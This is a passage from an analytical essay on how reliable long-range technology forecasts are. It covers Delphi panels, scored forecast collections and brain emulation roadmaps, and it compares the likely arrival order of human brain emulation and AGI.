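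False agreement can make the order in which technologies will arrive look more certain than it is. In the earlier example, where the arrival dates were independent, with medians of 2050 for AGI and 2060 for emulation, AGI had a 64% chance of coming first. Suppose a reader treats the spread of a panel's answers as the uncertainty of each date. If another round shrinks both spreads to five-eighths of their width, as typically happened in 1964, AGI's chance appears to rise to 71%, even if nobody has learned anything new about either technology.

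Sackman recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown that it worked. But Sackman acknowledged that the critique lacked a full survey of how organisations had applied the method, so the claim that most Delphi results were unreliable was a suggestion rather than a proven finding.

Gordon and Helmer had already answered several of these points in 1964. They argued that governments have to plan decades ahead and will rely on somebody's intuition whether or not anyone collects it carefully. They also argued that most objections to Delphi apply even more strongly to a committee or a single adviser. They conceded that panellists feel some pressure to conform, but thought it milder than the pressure of a famous colleague arguing across a table. A dissenter could also change the group's mind by giving good reasons, though they admitted they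 should have pressed harder for those reasons.

Experiments gave the method some support. More often than not, anonymous feedback made a group's estimates more accurate, while face-to-face discussion made them less accurate. How much people changed their answers depended partly on how far those answers were from the truth and from the group's median. This suggests that feedback may help because people who know the answer have a reason to keep their estimates, while those who are guessing move towards them.

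This probably works less well for technologies decades away. In an experiment with known answers, some participants may remember a relevant fact. No participant can know the date of the first brain emulation, so those who refuse to change their forecasts may be the most stubborn rather than the best informed. In the 1964 study, later rounds moved the date for correcting hereditary defects from 1993 to 2000, closer to the first clear successes of gene therapy, but moved the date for the machine with the high IQ from 1995 to 1990, further from its arrival.

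In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling (1977) asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. A review after only eight years can show that a panel was too optimistic about the near future, but not whether its more distant dates were in the right order.

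Delphi should also be compared with other forecasting methods. Mullins analysed 423 long-term forecasts and found that every method did better than uninformed guessing, but that forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. This is a reason to check a panel's dates against measured progress where measurements exist. For a technology with no trend to measure, expert opinion may still be the best evidence, and if a panel publishes its members' reasons, others can check them.

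## Other technology forecasts that have been scored

Researchers have scored several large collections of past forecasts, most of which did not come from Delphi panels. Reported success rates for long-range forecasts run from 14% to 76%, and much of that range comes from differences in how the studies scored the forecasts. The studies agree more closely that forecasts about computing and communications have come true more often than forecasts about physical machines, so a ranking that mixes the two will tend to put the physical technologies too early.

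### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities rate each prediction on a five-point scale. A score of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 meant a good one that had come true, 3 meant "not yet", and 4 and 5 meant different degrees of wrong. A prediction counted as correct if its average score was 2 or lower.

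About 45% of the forecasts passed. Albright then split the list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications were correct, while every other field, including transport, health, materials and defence, scored below about 50%. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

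Albright's explanation is that computers and communications were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, and the trend continued. There was no similar trend for human hibernation.

It is hard to tell whether 45% is a good score. Muehlhauser's 2016 review for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, found no baseline to compare Albright's results with. A poll of other experts in 1967 would have shown which forecasts seemed obvious at the time. Many forecasts were also vague. The judges agreed about satellite broadcasts but disagreed about the vaguer "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

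Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the main list. They also published a second list of 25 less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser takes this to mean probabilities between 17% and 83%. On that reading, everything on the main list should have been more than 83% likely, so a score of 45% implies extreme overconfidence. The book disclaims any attempt to predict particular aspects of the future, but the lists are hard to read as anything but predictions.

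All 100 innovations had the same deadline, so the list contains no order to score.

### Military technologies for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts about land warfare, nearly all for 2020. The forecasts came from five sources published between 1991 and 2000: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, a US Army project and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields, and at least four scored each one. A forecast counted as entirely true if a complete system in any country had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. The scientists could also give partial credit.

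The average mark was 0.76. The 38 forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors, cyber warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87. The 43 about physical technologies, such as weapons, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), though the evidence is weaker if half-right forecasts count as wrong (p = 0.035).

Some of the forecasts were easy. One was that a tank munition would be laser-guided, but Soviet tanks could already fire laser-guided missiles in the 1980s. Kott and Perconti also left out statements that were too vague to score, and removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made".

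Some forecasts in the collection contradict each other. Some sources expected aircraft to carry electromagnetic guns and lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while another expected neither weapon on any ground or air platform. Some of these forecasts had to be wrong, which partly explains why weapons aimed at visible targets had the lowest average, 0.50. The effect on the wider comparison is small. If each opposing pair scored one mark in total, removing both pairs would raise the physical average only to about 0.67.

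A larger omission is that Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that nobody forecast. They consider this a serious limitation because an army can lose to a weapon it failed to foresee. A forecast of which technology will arrive first can fail in the same way if its list of candidates leaves out the one that does.

### Whether and when

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter test. A forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 1990 for 2010, that meant between 2004 and 2016. Kott and Perconti report that about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones.

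Much of the difference between 14% and 76% comes from the different tests the two studies used. A technology that arrived in 1998 would fail Fye and colleagues' test because it came too early, but it would pass Kott and Perconti's, which only required the technology to exist by the deadline.

Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. They also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why.

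An expert who correctly predicts that X will arrive and Y never will has put the two in the right order without giving a date. However, if a high share of the predicted events happened, that may only mean that the experts chose easier events.

Later data from the same research group suggest the opposite. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) drew forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents that Open Philanthropy had helped to choose. The forecasts covered population, economics, energy and other subjects as well as technology. Analysts could check 435 forecasts, usually against at least two sources, and removed 12 extreme cases. The table uses the same 30% rule and leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

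| Method | Forecasts | Event happened at all | Happened close enough to the predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 67% | 49% |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 69% | 42% |
| Models | 107 | 59% | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 50% | 31% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 33% | 17% |
| Random guessing | – | – | 21% |

Experts came last on both measures. But almost all the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study, so the comparison is mostly between one unusually ambitious document and several others. Many of the trend forecasts were of urban populations, which are much easier to predict than breakthroughs.

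Mullins's conclusion that every method beats guessing is too strong for expert opinion. Expert opinion scored 17%, below the 21% that random guessing would achieve, though the difference could be chance. The statistical test could only show that a method was worse than guessing, and failing to show that is no evidence that the method was better.

Forecasts made more than 20 years ahead succeeded about as often as those made 10 years ahead (37% and 34%). However, the 30% rule allows an error of nine years on a 30-year forecast but only three on a 10-year one, so the longer forecasts were less precise in years.

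Mullins also found that, among the 236 events that happened, predicted dates were as likely to be too early as too late. The other 187 forecasts have no arrival date, and leaving them out excludes any technology that is overdue but has not yet arrived. A concordance score would include some of them, but Mullins did not calculate one.

### Well-known futurists

Professional futurists seldom publish scores for their own forecasts. In *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), a futurist writes that the usual first response to clients who ask about accuracy is to change the subject and explain that forecasts are tools for stimulating thought.

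When forecasters do claim a score, it depends heavily on who marks the predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed to be right 86% of the time, counting predictions that were off by a year or two. An outside reviewer who marked a public list of Kurzweil's predictions put the figure at 7%. The same reviewer gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. These scores are rough because only one person did the marking, but a few close calls can't explain the gap between 86% and 7%.

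The reviewer's main complaint was that futurists apply one big idea to every subject. Kurzweil's idea was that progress accelerates, a pattern seen in computer chips, and he applied it to the human body. In 2001 he wrote that human lifespans were growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years they would be growing by more than a year every year. American life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years a year, and the rate did not increase.

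People with deep knowledge of a field, such as Microsoft's early leaders, did better. But the reviewer picked these forecasters from memory, and people tend to remember forecasters who were right, so their success may not contradict Wise's finding that expertise in a subject was unrelated to accuracy.

### Six disruptive technologies for 2025

Some lists have reached their deadlines only recently. For the US National Intelligence Council's *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008), analysts at a consulting firm narrowed 102 technologies down to the six they thought most likely to strengthen or weaken American power by 2025. This is roughly what happened to each:

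| Technology | Position by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Energy storage | Battery-powered and plug-in hybrid cars made up more than a fifth of new car sales worldwide, but hydrogen cars remained rare |
| Internet of Things | Connected devices were common in homes and workplaces, but not in food packaging or furniture |
| Service robots | Drones had changed warfare and robot vacuum cleaners were common, but general household robots were not |
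| Biofuels | They supplied about 6% of the energy for US transport, mostly from food crops |
| Clean coal | Only a handful of coal power stations captured their carbon dioxide |
| Treatments for ageing | None had been shown to slow ageing in people |

The first two came closest to the analysts' hopes. No one can properly score the list, because the analysts wrote four scenarios for each technology and gave none of them a probability. In the biofuels scenarios, for example, the industry stalls, grows with subsidies, grows without them, or booms, so almost any outcome would resemble one of the four. The actual outcome is closest to "Stalled", in which biofuels reach 5% of US transport fuel.

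The analysts did not rank the six technologies by date, but their comments imply that some would arrive before others. They called biofuels the only near-term alternative to petrol and diesel, since hydrogen would need new infrastructure. Biofuels did stay well ahead of hydrogen, but this was easy to predict because they were already widely used in 2008.

The analysts expected much of the hardware for robots to be ready by 2025 but thought truly intelligent robots were unlikely, because AI would be the main obstacle. They were right about robots, but AI first became useful for tasks that don't require a body, such as writing software. The six technologies they assessed included neither AI nor hydraulic fracturing. Fracturing made the United States the world's largest oil producer and removed much of the dependence on foreign oil that the analysts feared.

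### Twenty-one tipping points

The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) is more useful for testing order because it gives a date for every item. It reports 816 responses from executives and experts in information and communications technology, who said when each of 21 "tipping points" would occur. The outcome is reasonably clear for 13 of them:

| Tipping point | Average expected year | Expected it by 2025 | Arrived by December 2026? |
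|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of people have unlimited free data storage | 2018 | 91% | No |
| 10% of reading glasses connect to the internet | 2023 | 86% | No |
| 80% of people have a digital presence | 2023 | 84% | No |
| First implantable mobile phone on sale | 2023 | 82% | No |
| 90% of people use smartphones | 2023 | 81% | No |
| First tax collected through a blockchain | 2023 | 73% | Yes, 2018 |
| 90% of people have regular internet access | 2024 | 79% | No |
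| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 2024 | 76% | No |
| Appliances and devices receive most home internet traffic | 2024 | 70% | No |
| 5% of consumer products are 3D-printed | 2025 | 81% | No |
| Car sharing provides more trips than private cars | 2025 | 67% | No |
| 10% of cars on US roads are driverless | 2026 | 78% | No |
| First AI on a company's board | 2026 | 45% | Yes, 2025 |

Both arrivals are debatable. Ohio began letting businesses pay taxes in bitcoin in 2018, but a payment company converted the bitcoin into dollars. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI system a vote on its board in 2025, though a Hong Kong investment firm had announced something similar in 2014.

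The forecast order has a concordance of 0.41 (9.5 of 23 comparable pairs, counting ties as half), slightly worse than guessing. This figure is very fragile because it rests on only two arrivals. It rises to 0.73 without the AI board member and falls to 0.05 without the blockchain tax. The AI board member lowers the concordance so much because respondents thought it the least likely of all 21 to arrive by 2025.

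The order differs between the survey's two summaries. The average date for the blockchain tax was three years earlier than for driverless cars, but more respondents expected driverless cars by 2025 (78% against 73%). One likely reason is that the World Economic Forum left out everyone who answered "never" when it calculated the average dates. If many people thought a blockchain tax would never happen, their answers would lower its share without making its average date later.

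Wording spoils most of the other eight items. Three had arguably happened before the survey:

- The first city of more than 50,000 people without traffic lights was due in 2026, but Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, already had none. Police officers direct its traffic.
- The first government to replace its census with big data was due in 2023. Denmark replaced its census forms with administrative registers in 1981, which counts if those registers are big data.
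- The first robotic pharmacist in the US was due in 2021, but a San Francisco hospital had opened a robotic pharmacy in 2011.

Four more forecasts depend on definitions, such as whether a smartwatch counts as clothing. The last, that 10% of world GDP would be stored on blockchains, was not due until 2027.

Nearly all 21 items involve software, and their thresholds explain much of why they fared worse than other computing forecasts. Thirteen items required a large number or share, such as 90% of all people, and none of these has clearly been met. The two items that have clearly arrived were among the eight "firsts", which need only one example. Smartphones worked very well in 2015, but getting one to 90% of the world's people also requires income, electricity and time. Kott and Perconti's forecasts did well partly because a single tested system was enough to fulfill them.

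### Correcting a mixed ranking

Albright's results give a rough idea of how large the bias in a mixed ranking could be. About 80% of the computing forecasts came true by 2000. The figure for the whole list was 45%, so the other fields must have averaged less, perhaps 40%. Take one forecast from each group, both with the same deadline, and assume that their outcomes are independent:

- The computing technology alone arrives in time with probability 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%.
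- The other technology alone arrives in time with probability 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%.
- Both arrive in time with probability 32%, and neither does with probability 12%.

If only one of the two technologies meets the deadline, the odds are 6 to 1 that it is the computing technology, although the forecasters treated the two alike. Kott and Perconti's averages of 0.87 and 0.65 give odds of about 3.6 to 1. Neither study shows which technology came first when both arrive.

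AGI is mainly an information technology, while molecular nanotechnology is a physical one. Brain-computer integration depends on surgery and materials that living tissue will tolerate. Brain emulation needs both computers and a way to scan an entire brain, so it cannot arrive until both are ready. If a panel gives all four the same date, this record suggests that AGI will probably come first.

However, an AGI forecast is not a typical computing forecast. The computing forecasts that came true in Albright's study were mostly about computers and communications becoming cheaper and more common, while the high-IQ machine that the 1964 panel predicted arrived more than thirty years late. Physical technologies do not always arrive late. Batteries did better than most of the 2008 list because manufacturers kept making them cheaper, which is the kind of trend that Albright thought made the computing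 forecasts accurate. A forecaster should therefore check whether a technology has a steady record of improvement before adjusting its forecast date because of its field.

The size of the correction is even less certain than its direction. Most of these forecasters gave no probabilities, so we can't tell from their scores how much less confident they should have been about physical technologies. The researchers also chose which documents to score and dropped the vaguest forecasts. A 6 to 1 advantage for items on a 1967 list could be much too high or too low for AGI and nanotechnology.

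## Roadmaps and models of brain emulation

Forecasters can estimate when a technology will arrive by listing the parts it needs, estimating a date for each, and taking the latest one, since the technology won't work until every part is ready. This method is called decomposition, and it differs from a survey, which asks experts for a single date for the whole technology. It suits brain emulation better than AGI because researchers broadly agree on the main parts that emulation needs. Estimates made this way for a human emulation range from the 2040s to the 2110s, and most of that range is later than the dates that forecasters now give for AGI.

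A complete emulation requires every part, so it is less likely to be ready by a given date than any single part. If three independent parts each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2050, there is a 12.5% chance that all three will be. For an even chance of a complete emulation by then, each part would need about a 79% chance of being ready.

### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom based their 2008 list of parts on a two-day workshop in Oxford. It has three main capabilities:

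- **Scanning:** A laboratory must preserve a brain, cut it up and image all of it in enough detail to show the connections between neurons.
- **Translation:** Software must trace every cell through the images, identify its type and connections, and estimate how each one behaves. The result is a model that a computer can run.
- **Simulation:** A computer must have enough memory and speed to run the model, along with a simulated body and surroundings.

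The milestones run from simple animals such as worms to insects, mice, larger mammals and finally people. Researchers can work on most parts at once, but slow progress on one part can reduce demand and funding for the others.

The largest unknown was how much detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels, from broad mental functions down to quantum effects, and most workshop participants thought the answer lay between levels 4 and 6. For each level they calculated when $1 million would buy a computer fast enough to run a human brain in real time:

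| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the state of each connection | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Electrical activity in each small section of a neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |

The two columns of dates assume different rates of progress. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times cheaper for the same speed every 6.4 years, and supercomputers every 3.7 years. A $1 billion project could therefore start about 19 years earlier at the first rate, or 11 at the second. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough.

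The supercomputer dates have turned out far too early. They implied that $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2019, but the first supercomputer to reach that speed on the standard test, Frontier, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million. The slower trend has been fairly accurate. It implied that $1 million would buy 10¹⁵ operations per second by 2023, when it bought roughly 33 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together perform about 2 × 10¹⁵. If the slower trend continues, a $1 billion project could run a level 5 emulation in about 2049.

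Computing was the easiest part to forecast because games, business and science all pay for faster computers. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the hardest parts to forecast were those with little use outside emulation, such as estimating the strength of a neural connection from an image. Few people work on these problems, so there is little past progress to extrapolate. The years in the table are the earliest possible dates for each level, because the other parts could take much longer than computing.

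### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added dates for the other parts. A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. Each run of Sandberg's model works as follows:

1. Draw the level of detail from a bell curve centred near level 5. This determines how much computing power the emulation needs.
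2. Draw a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, treating each tenfold range as equally likely.
3. Draw a path for the future price of computing. Sandberg made these paths by resampling historical data and fitting an S-shaped curve, so that progress eventually levels off. The hardware is ready once the budget buys enough power.
4. Draw the year in which serious work on scanning whole brains begins, at some point in the next 30 years.
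5. Draw the time that scanning then takes, from a bell curve centred on 10 years.
6. Draw the time researchers need to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. This has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
7. Take the latest of the three dates for hardware, scanning and neuroscience.

In a hypothetical run, serious research starts in 2030 and the hardware is ready in 2058. Scanning takes 14 years and the neuroscience takes 25, so scanning is ready in 2044 and the neuroscience in 2055. Emulation arrives in 2058, when the hardware is ready. If the neuroscience took 35 years instead, emulation would arrive in 2065, seven years after the hardware was ready.

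In 20% of the 100,000 runs, computing levels off too soon for emulation to arrive. Among the remaining runs, the median arrival date is 2064, half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% come before 2040. When all runs are counted, emulation has a 50% chance of existing by roughly 2072. This later date is the right one for forecasting which technology will arrive first, because it accounts for the chance that emulation never arrives.

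Hardware was the last part to arrive in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. If hardware comes last, people will probably see emulations of smaller animals first and have time to prepare. If neuroscience comes last, human emulation could arrive suddenly, and computers might already be powerful enough to run huge numbers of copies.

The path of computing prices affects the date most among the alternatives that Sandberg tested:

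| Path of computing prices | Median date | Middle half of dates | Runs in which emulation never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve, main data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| S-shaped curve, older data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Not given |

In the last row, removing the limit on computing surprisingly delays emulation by half a century, because steady growth at the long-term average rate doesn't capture the faster progress after 2000. The older data give the earliest median, but emulation fails in more than half of those runs, so its overall chance of arriving never reaches 50%.

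Sandberg judged that the alternatives did not change the conclusions drastically. That is fair for the conclusion that emulation could go from very unlikely to likely within a few decades, but the alternatives do matter for forecasting whether emulation or AGI will arrive first. If AGI arrives in the 2050s, moving the emulation date from 2064 to 2115 would put emulation more than 50 years behind AGI instead of close to it.

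Hardware may also matter less than the model assumed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that one real-time emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips. At about $30,000 each, 20,000 chips would cost $600 million, which is within Sandberg's largest budget. The biggest AI data centres already have more chips than that. The estimate assumes a fairly simple model of each neuron and software savings that nobody has demonstrated at this scale. But if it is right, the date now depends almost entirely on steps 4 to 6.

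Sandberg called the model's inputs "the author's own guesses", and the one for neuroscience is the weakest. Forecasters normally look at how long similar problems took to solve. Sandberg doubted that this could work for turning scans into models, because researchers will discover what kind of problem it is only after making a lot of progress on it.

### Looking for the slowest part

Jeff Alstott argued in *Will We Hit a Wall?* (2013) that brain emulation depends on a large network of technologies, and that most forecasts consider only some of them. Such forecasts could miss a bottleneck, a slow technology that delays emulation even if the others are ready. Alstott's method is to describe the network in detail, forecast each technology in it, and look for the ones that will hold back the rest. Alstott showed that this can work even when the forecasts are noisy.

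Suppose, with invented numbers, that emulation needs ten technologies. Nine will be ready in 2045 and one in 2070, and forecasts of each date have random errors with a standard deviation of ten years. The technology with the latest forecast date will be the true bottleneck about four times in five, compared with one in ten for a technology picked at random. Researchers would then know where extra work could bring emulation forward, even though they could not predict its arrival date precisely.

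However, the same noise makes the overall date too late. If all ten technologies will be ready in 2045, the latest of the ten forecasts will still be about 2060 on average, because some forecasts will be too late by chance. A longer list makes this worse. Comparing a detailed decomposition of emulation with a single guess about AGI can therefore make emulation look slower than it is.

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence and the Importance of Nanoscale Neural Probes* (2017), Daniel Eth compared brain emulation with neuromorphic AI and with AGI built from scratch. Eth thought emulation was unlikely without probes small enough to record from structures smaller than a cell, where much of the brain's information processing happens. Neuromorphic AI could be built with a rougher understanding of the brain. Better probes would therefore make emulation more likely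 to arrive before neuromorphic AI, which Eth considered the more dangerous of the two.

The difficulty of recording from living brains supports Eth's choice of bottleneck. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain individually and at the same time. But better probes would give AI developers useful data long before anyone completed an emulation. They would change whether emulation or neuromorphic AI came first only if they helped emulation more, and ordinary AI research could still reach AGI before either.

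Decomposition can also separate different routes to the same goal. The Singularity Institute's web tool *The Uncertain Future* asked users for separate probability distributions for neuromorphic AI and for other kinds of AI. When any one route is enough, the goal's arrival date is the earliest date among the routes rather than the latest. If a user gives neuromorphic AI a 30% chance by 2040 and other AI a 40% chance, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one exists by then is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%.

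Separate distributions, unlike a single date for "AI", also let a user work out which route is more likely to come first. Like Sandberg's model, the tool could make people's guesses consistent but not accurate.

### Is emulation easier to predict than AI?

Muehlhauser and Salamon argued in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) that the arrival of brain emulation may be easier to predict than that of other AI. Emulation is largely an engineering problem, since it would mostly mean scaling up existing tools such as microscopes and brain simulations. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly thought in 2008 that emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas AI had no clear measure of how far away success was.

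Evidence since then supports the claim for some parts of emulation but not for the whole. The slower of the two computing trends was close to correct. Simulations have also grown larger. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, but 14,000 chips needed ten hours to simulate five minutes of activity.

That simulation was not an emulation. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan about a million times too coarse to show single cells. They also gave each neuron far fewer connections than a real one has. Anyone forecasting from the number of simulated neurons would have counted this as a near-success, even though the simulated brain was largely invented.

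Simple animals are a better test. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to *attempting* to emulate an invertebrate immediately. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986, but forty years later there is still no convincing digital worm. Computers from the 1980s could have run one, but researchers lack the data to set the model's parameters. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons, and recording a crawling worm is even harder because its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second.

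Defenders of the engineering view can reply that hardly anyone has tried. OpenWorm, the best-known attempt, lists about 125 contributors after a decade, according to Schons in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, while the Human Genome Project involved thousands of scientists. A much larger effort might well have succeeded. But forecasting a date also requires predicting how much effort people will make, which can't be inferred from the capabilities of microscopes.

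A weaker version of the claim is that decomposition can predict only the *latest* plausible date. If known methods keep improving at known rates, emulation will arrive by a certain year even without new ideas. A shortcut could bring it forward, but nobody can predict when one will be found. For example, if level 4 turned out to be detailed enough, emulation would need 10,000 times less computing power than at level 5, and on the slower trend the hardware would be ready 26 years sooner.

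Even the latest date for emulation is predictable only if all the remaining work is engineering. If nobody discovers how to turn a scan into a working model, emulation will never arrive, however good microscopes become. The computing trend gives only an earliest date, because emulation at a given level of detail cannot run in real time until computers are fast enough. It could arrive any number of years after that.

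AI shows that a technology can advance quickly without a list of the components it will need. The 2026 post lists 20 major innovations in deep learning, the method behind modern AI, and classes only two as drawing heavily on neuroscience. It classes thirteen as drawing nothing meaningful from it, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An AI roadmap written in 2008 could not have included the transformer, which researchers invented in 2017. The lack of a roadmap made AGI harder to forecast, but it didn't stop AI from overtaking emulation.

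This also makes the two fields hard to compare. Emulation researchers can list dozens of unsolved problems, which can make emulation look further away than AGI, even if AGI has just as many that nobody has noticed yet.

### Current estimates

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* reviews progress since the 2008 roadmap. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of several fruit fly brains, and they can now collect data from living neurons about 100 times as fast as in 2008. The main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains are now memory and the speed of connections between chips, rather than raw processing power.

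The report describes the lack of data as a more fundamental problem. Few datasets combine a brain's wiring with recordings from the same animal, and researchers still cannot reliably infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure. They also don't know which biological details an emulation needs. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so a few large grants could change the pace of the field.

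Schons, who led the report, breaks the remaining work into stages:

| Stage | Time or date | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate emulation of an insect or young fish | 3–8 years | About $100 million |
| Software that traces neurons without human checking | 3–5 years | $5–50 million |
| Tests of whether software can predict a neuron's activity from its structure | 2–10 years | $50–100 million |
| First mouse emulation | Mid-2030s | About $1 billion |
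| First human emulation | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars |

The last two dates are optimistic and assume generous funding and no major setbacks. Schons's more conservative estimate adds 10 to 20 years to the mouse date and 20 to 50 to the human one, which puts the first human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. That range is still earlier than the neuroscientists' median of 2125, though they were asked about a much more faithful copy.

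The late 2040s is an optimistic date for a human brain emulation, because a human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain. If costs fall as steadily as they have for computer chips, Schons expects a thousandfold improvement to take about 20 years, which would put the human emulation in the mid-2050s. Emulating a human brain by the late 2040s would require costs to fall faster than that, though not as fast as they did for DNA sequencing, where a similar improvement might take less than ten years. Schons also warns that some of the best tools for mice, such as genetically engineered neurons that glow when active, do not transfer to people.

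On current trends, recording every neuron in a mouse brain is decades away, and it may be impossible in a human. Schons's mouse date therefore relies on the third stage in the table, in which software would learn to predict activity from structure, much as speech recognition learns to turn sound into text. Encouragingly, the size of a connection in mice does predict its strength, but nobody has shown that the method works for a whole brain, and Schons calls it speculative.

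The first human emulation would be a generic brain built from many people's data, not an upload of one person. Schons says that a viable emulation must include the changes in wiring that come with experience. But the budget for the insect stage leaves the cost of modelling those changes blank because it is too uncertain to guess. A model without such changes could respond to its surroundings for a short time but could not learn, so it could hardly replace a human worker.

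### Emulation after AGI

The 2026 post argues that AGI will almost certainly come first. It cites expert estimates that put human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, and forecasts AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten.

The conclusion depends more on the AGI date than on the emulation date. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. That is slightly later than Schons's optimistic date for emulation, so if the experts' date is accepted, emulation could plausibly come first. It would still be less likely to, because Schons's date requires every stage to go well, while 2050 is the middle of the experts' range.

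Funding could also change the result. According to the post, emulation would arrive much sooner if it received the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that now go to AI, but that much funding is unlikely before AGI.

If AGI arrives first, it could quickly do the tracing, programming and experimental design. The post argues that emulation would still take about a year or more because the remaining work is physical, and most of it has to happen in sequence:

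| Step | Time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons change with experience | 3–12 months | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Scanning and testing a mouse brain | 2–4 months | Each failed attempt costs weeks or months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Laboratories must preserve, expand, stain and image the tissue |

The steps add up to 7 to 20 months. This roughly fits the post's text, which gives about six months as a very optimistic total and more than twelve as more realistic. Its summary says emulation could come "several years after AGI", which is longer than the steps imply. Several years would be reasonable if early attempts failed or if researchers insisted on testing monkeys before people.

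Nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes, but the scanning estimate starts from a claim that 20 of them did so in about four years. Schons cites a similar figure, 20 microscopes for five years, as a projection from the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder. A human brain is 2,400 times larger than a mouse brain, so scanning one would take a single microscope about 190,000 years based on the first figure or 240,000 based on the second, which makes little difference to the estimate.

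The post's schedule relies on a faster method called expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue with a gel so that its smallest parts are visible under cheaper light microscopes. The best current system would need about 900,000 microscope-years for a human brain. The post reduces this to 16,000 by assuming that engineers can combine the method with optics that are 56 times faster but not yet sharp enough.

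Even with the faster optics, finishing the scan in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost between $11 billion and $16 billion, close to the post's rough figure of $10 billion. The post assumes that factories could build them while laboratories were still studying neurons. If manufacturing took longer than that research, it would determine when brain emulation arrived.

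A superintelligence might find a better way to scan brains, but the post argues that this is doubtful because any method must collect an enormous amount of information from details about 15 nanometres across, spread through more than a litre of tissue. The post acknowledges that its search for alternatives was limited. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that molecular nanotechnology could provide many new scanning methods, perhaps including some that leave the brain alive. If AGI led quickly to nanotechnology, emulation might arrive sooner than the post forecasts, but still after AGI.

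Other delays could make the gap much longer. Some faults in an emulation might appear only after months of learning and remembering. By the post's estimate, emulations could run at up to five times human speed, so observing one through a year of its own experience would take at least ten weeks. That test would come after the human scan, and the table includes no time for it.

After AGI, people might also lose interest in emulation. The post's central estimate is that an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour to run, at $2 an hour per chip. Each hour of human-speed work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a skilled person and probably far less for AI. Companies would have no commercial reason to build emulations for ordinary work, so somebody would have to want them for another purpose, such as safety research or preserving a particular person.

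The speed limit also weakens one of the main safety arguments for emulation. Bostrom imagined a project with a six-month lead and emulations running 100,000 times faster than a brain, which gave them 50,000 years to work on controlling AI. At five times human speed, six months gives each emulation only two and a half years. A project could run many copies, but at 20,000 chips each, even a thousand copies would need 20 million chips. Future hardware might be much faster, so this limits only early emulations.

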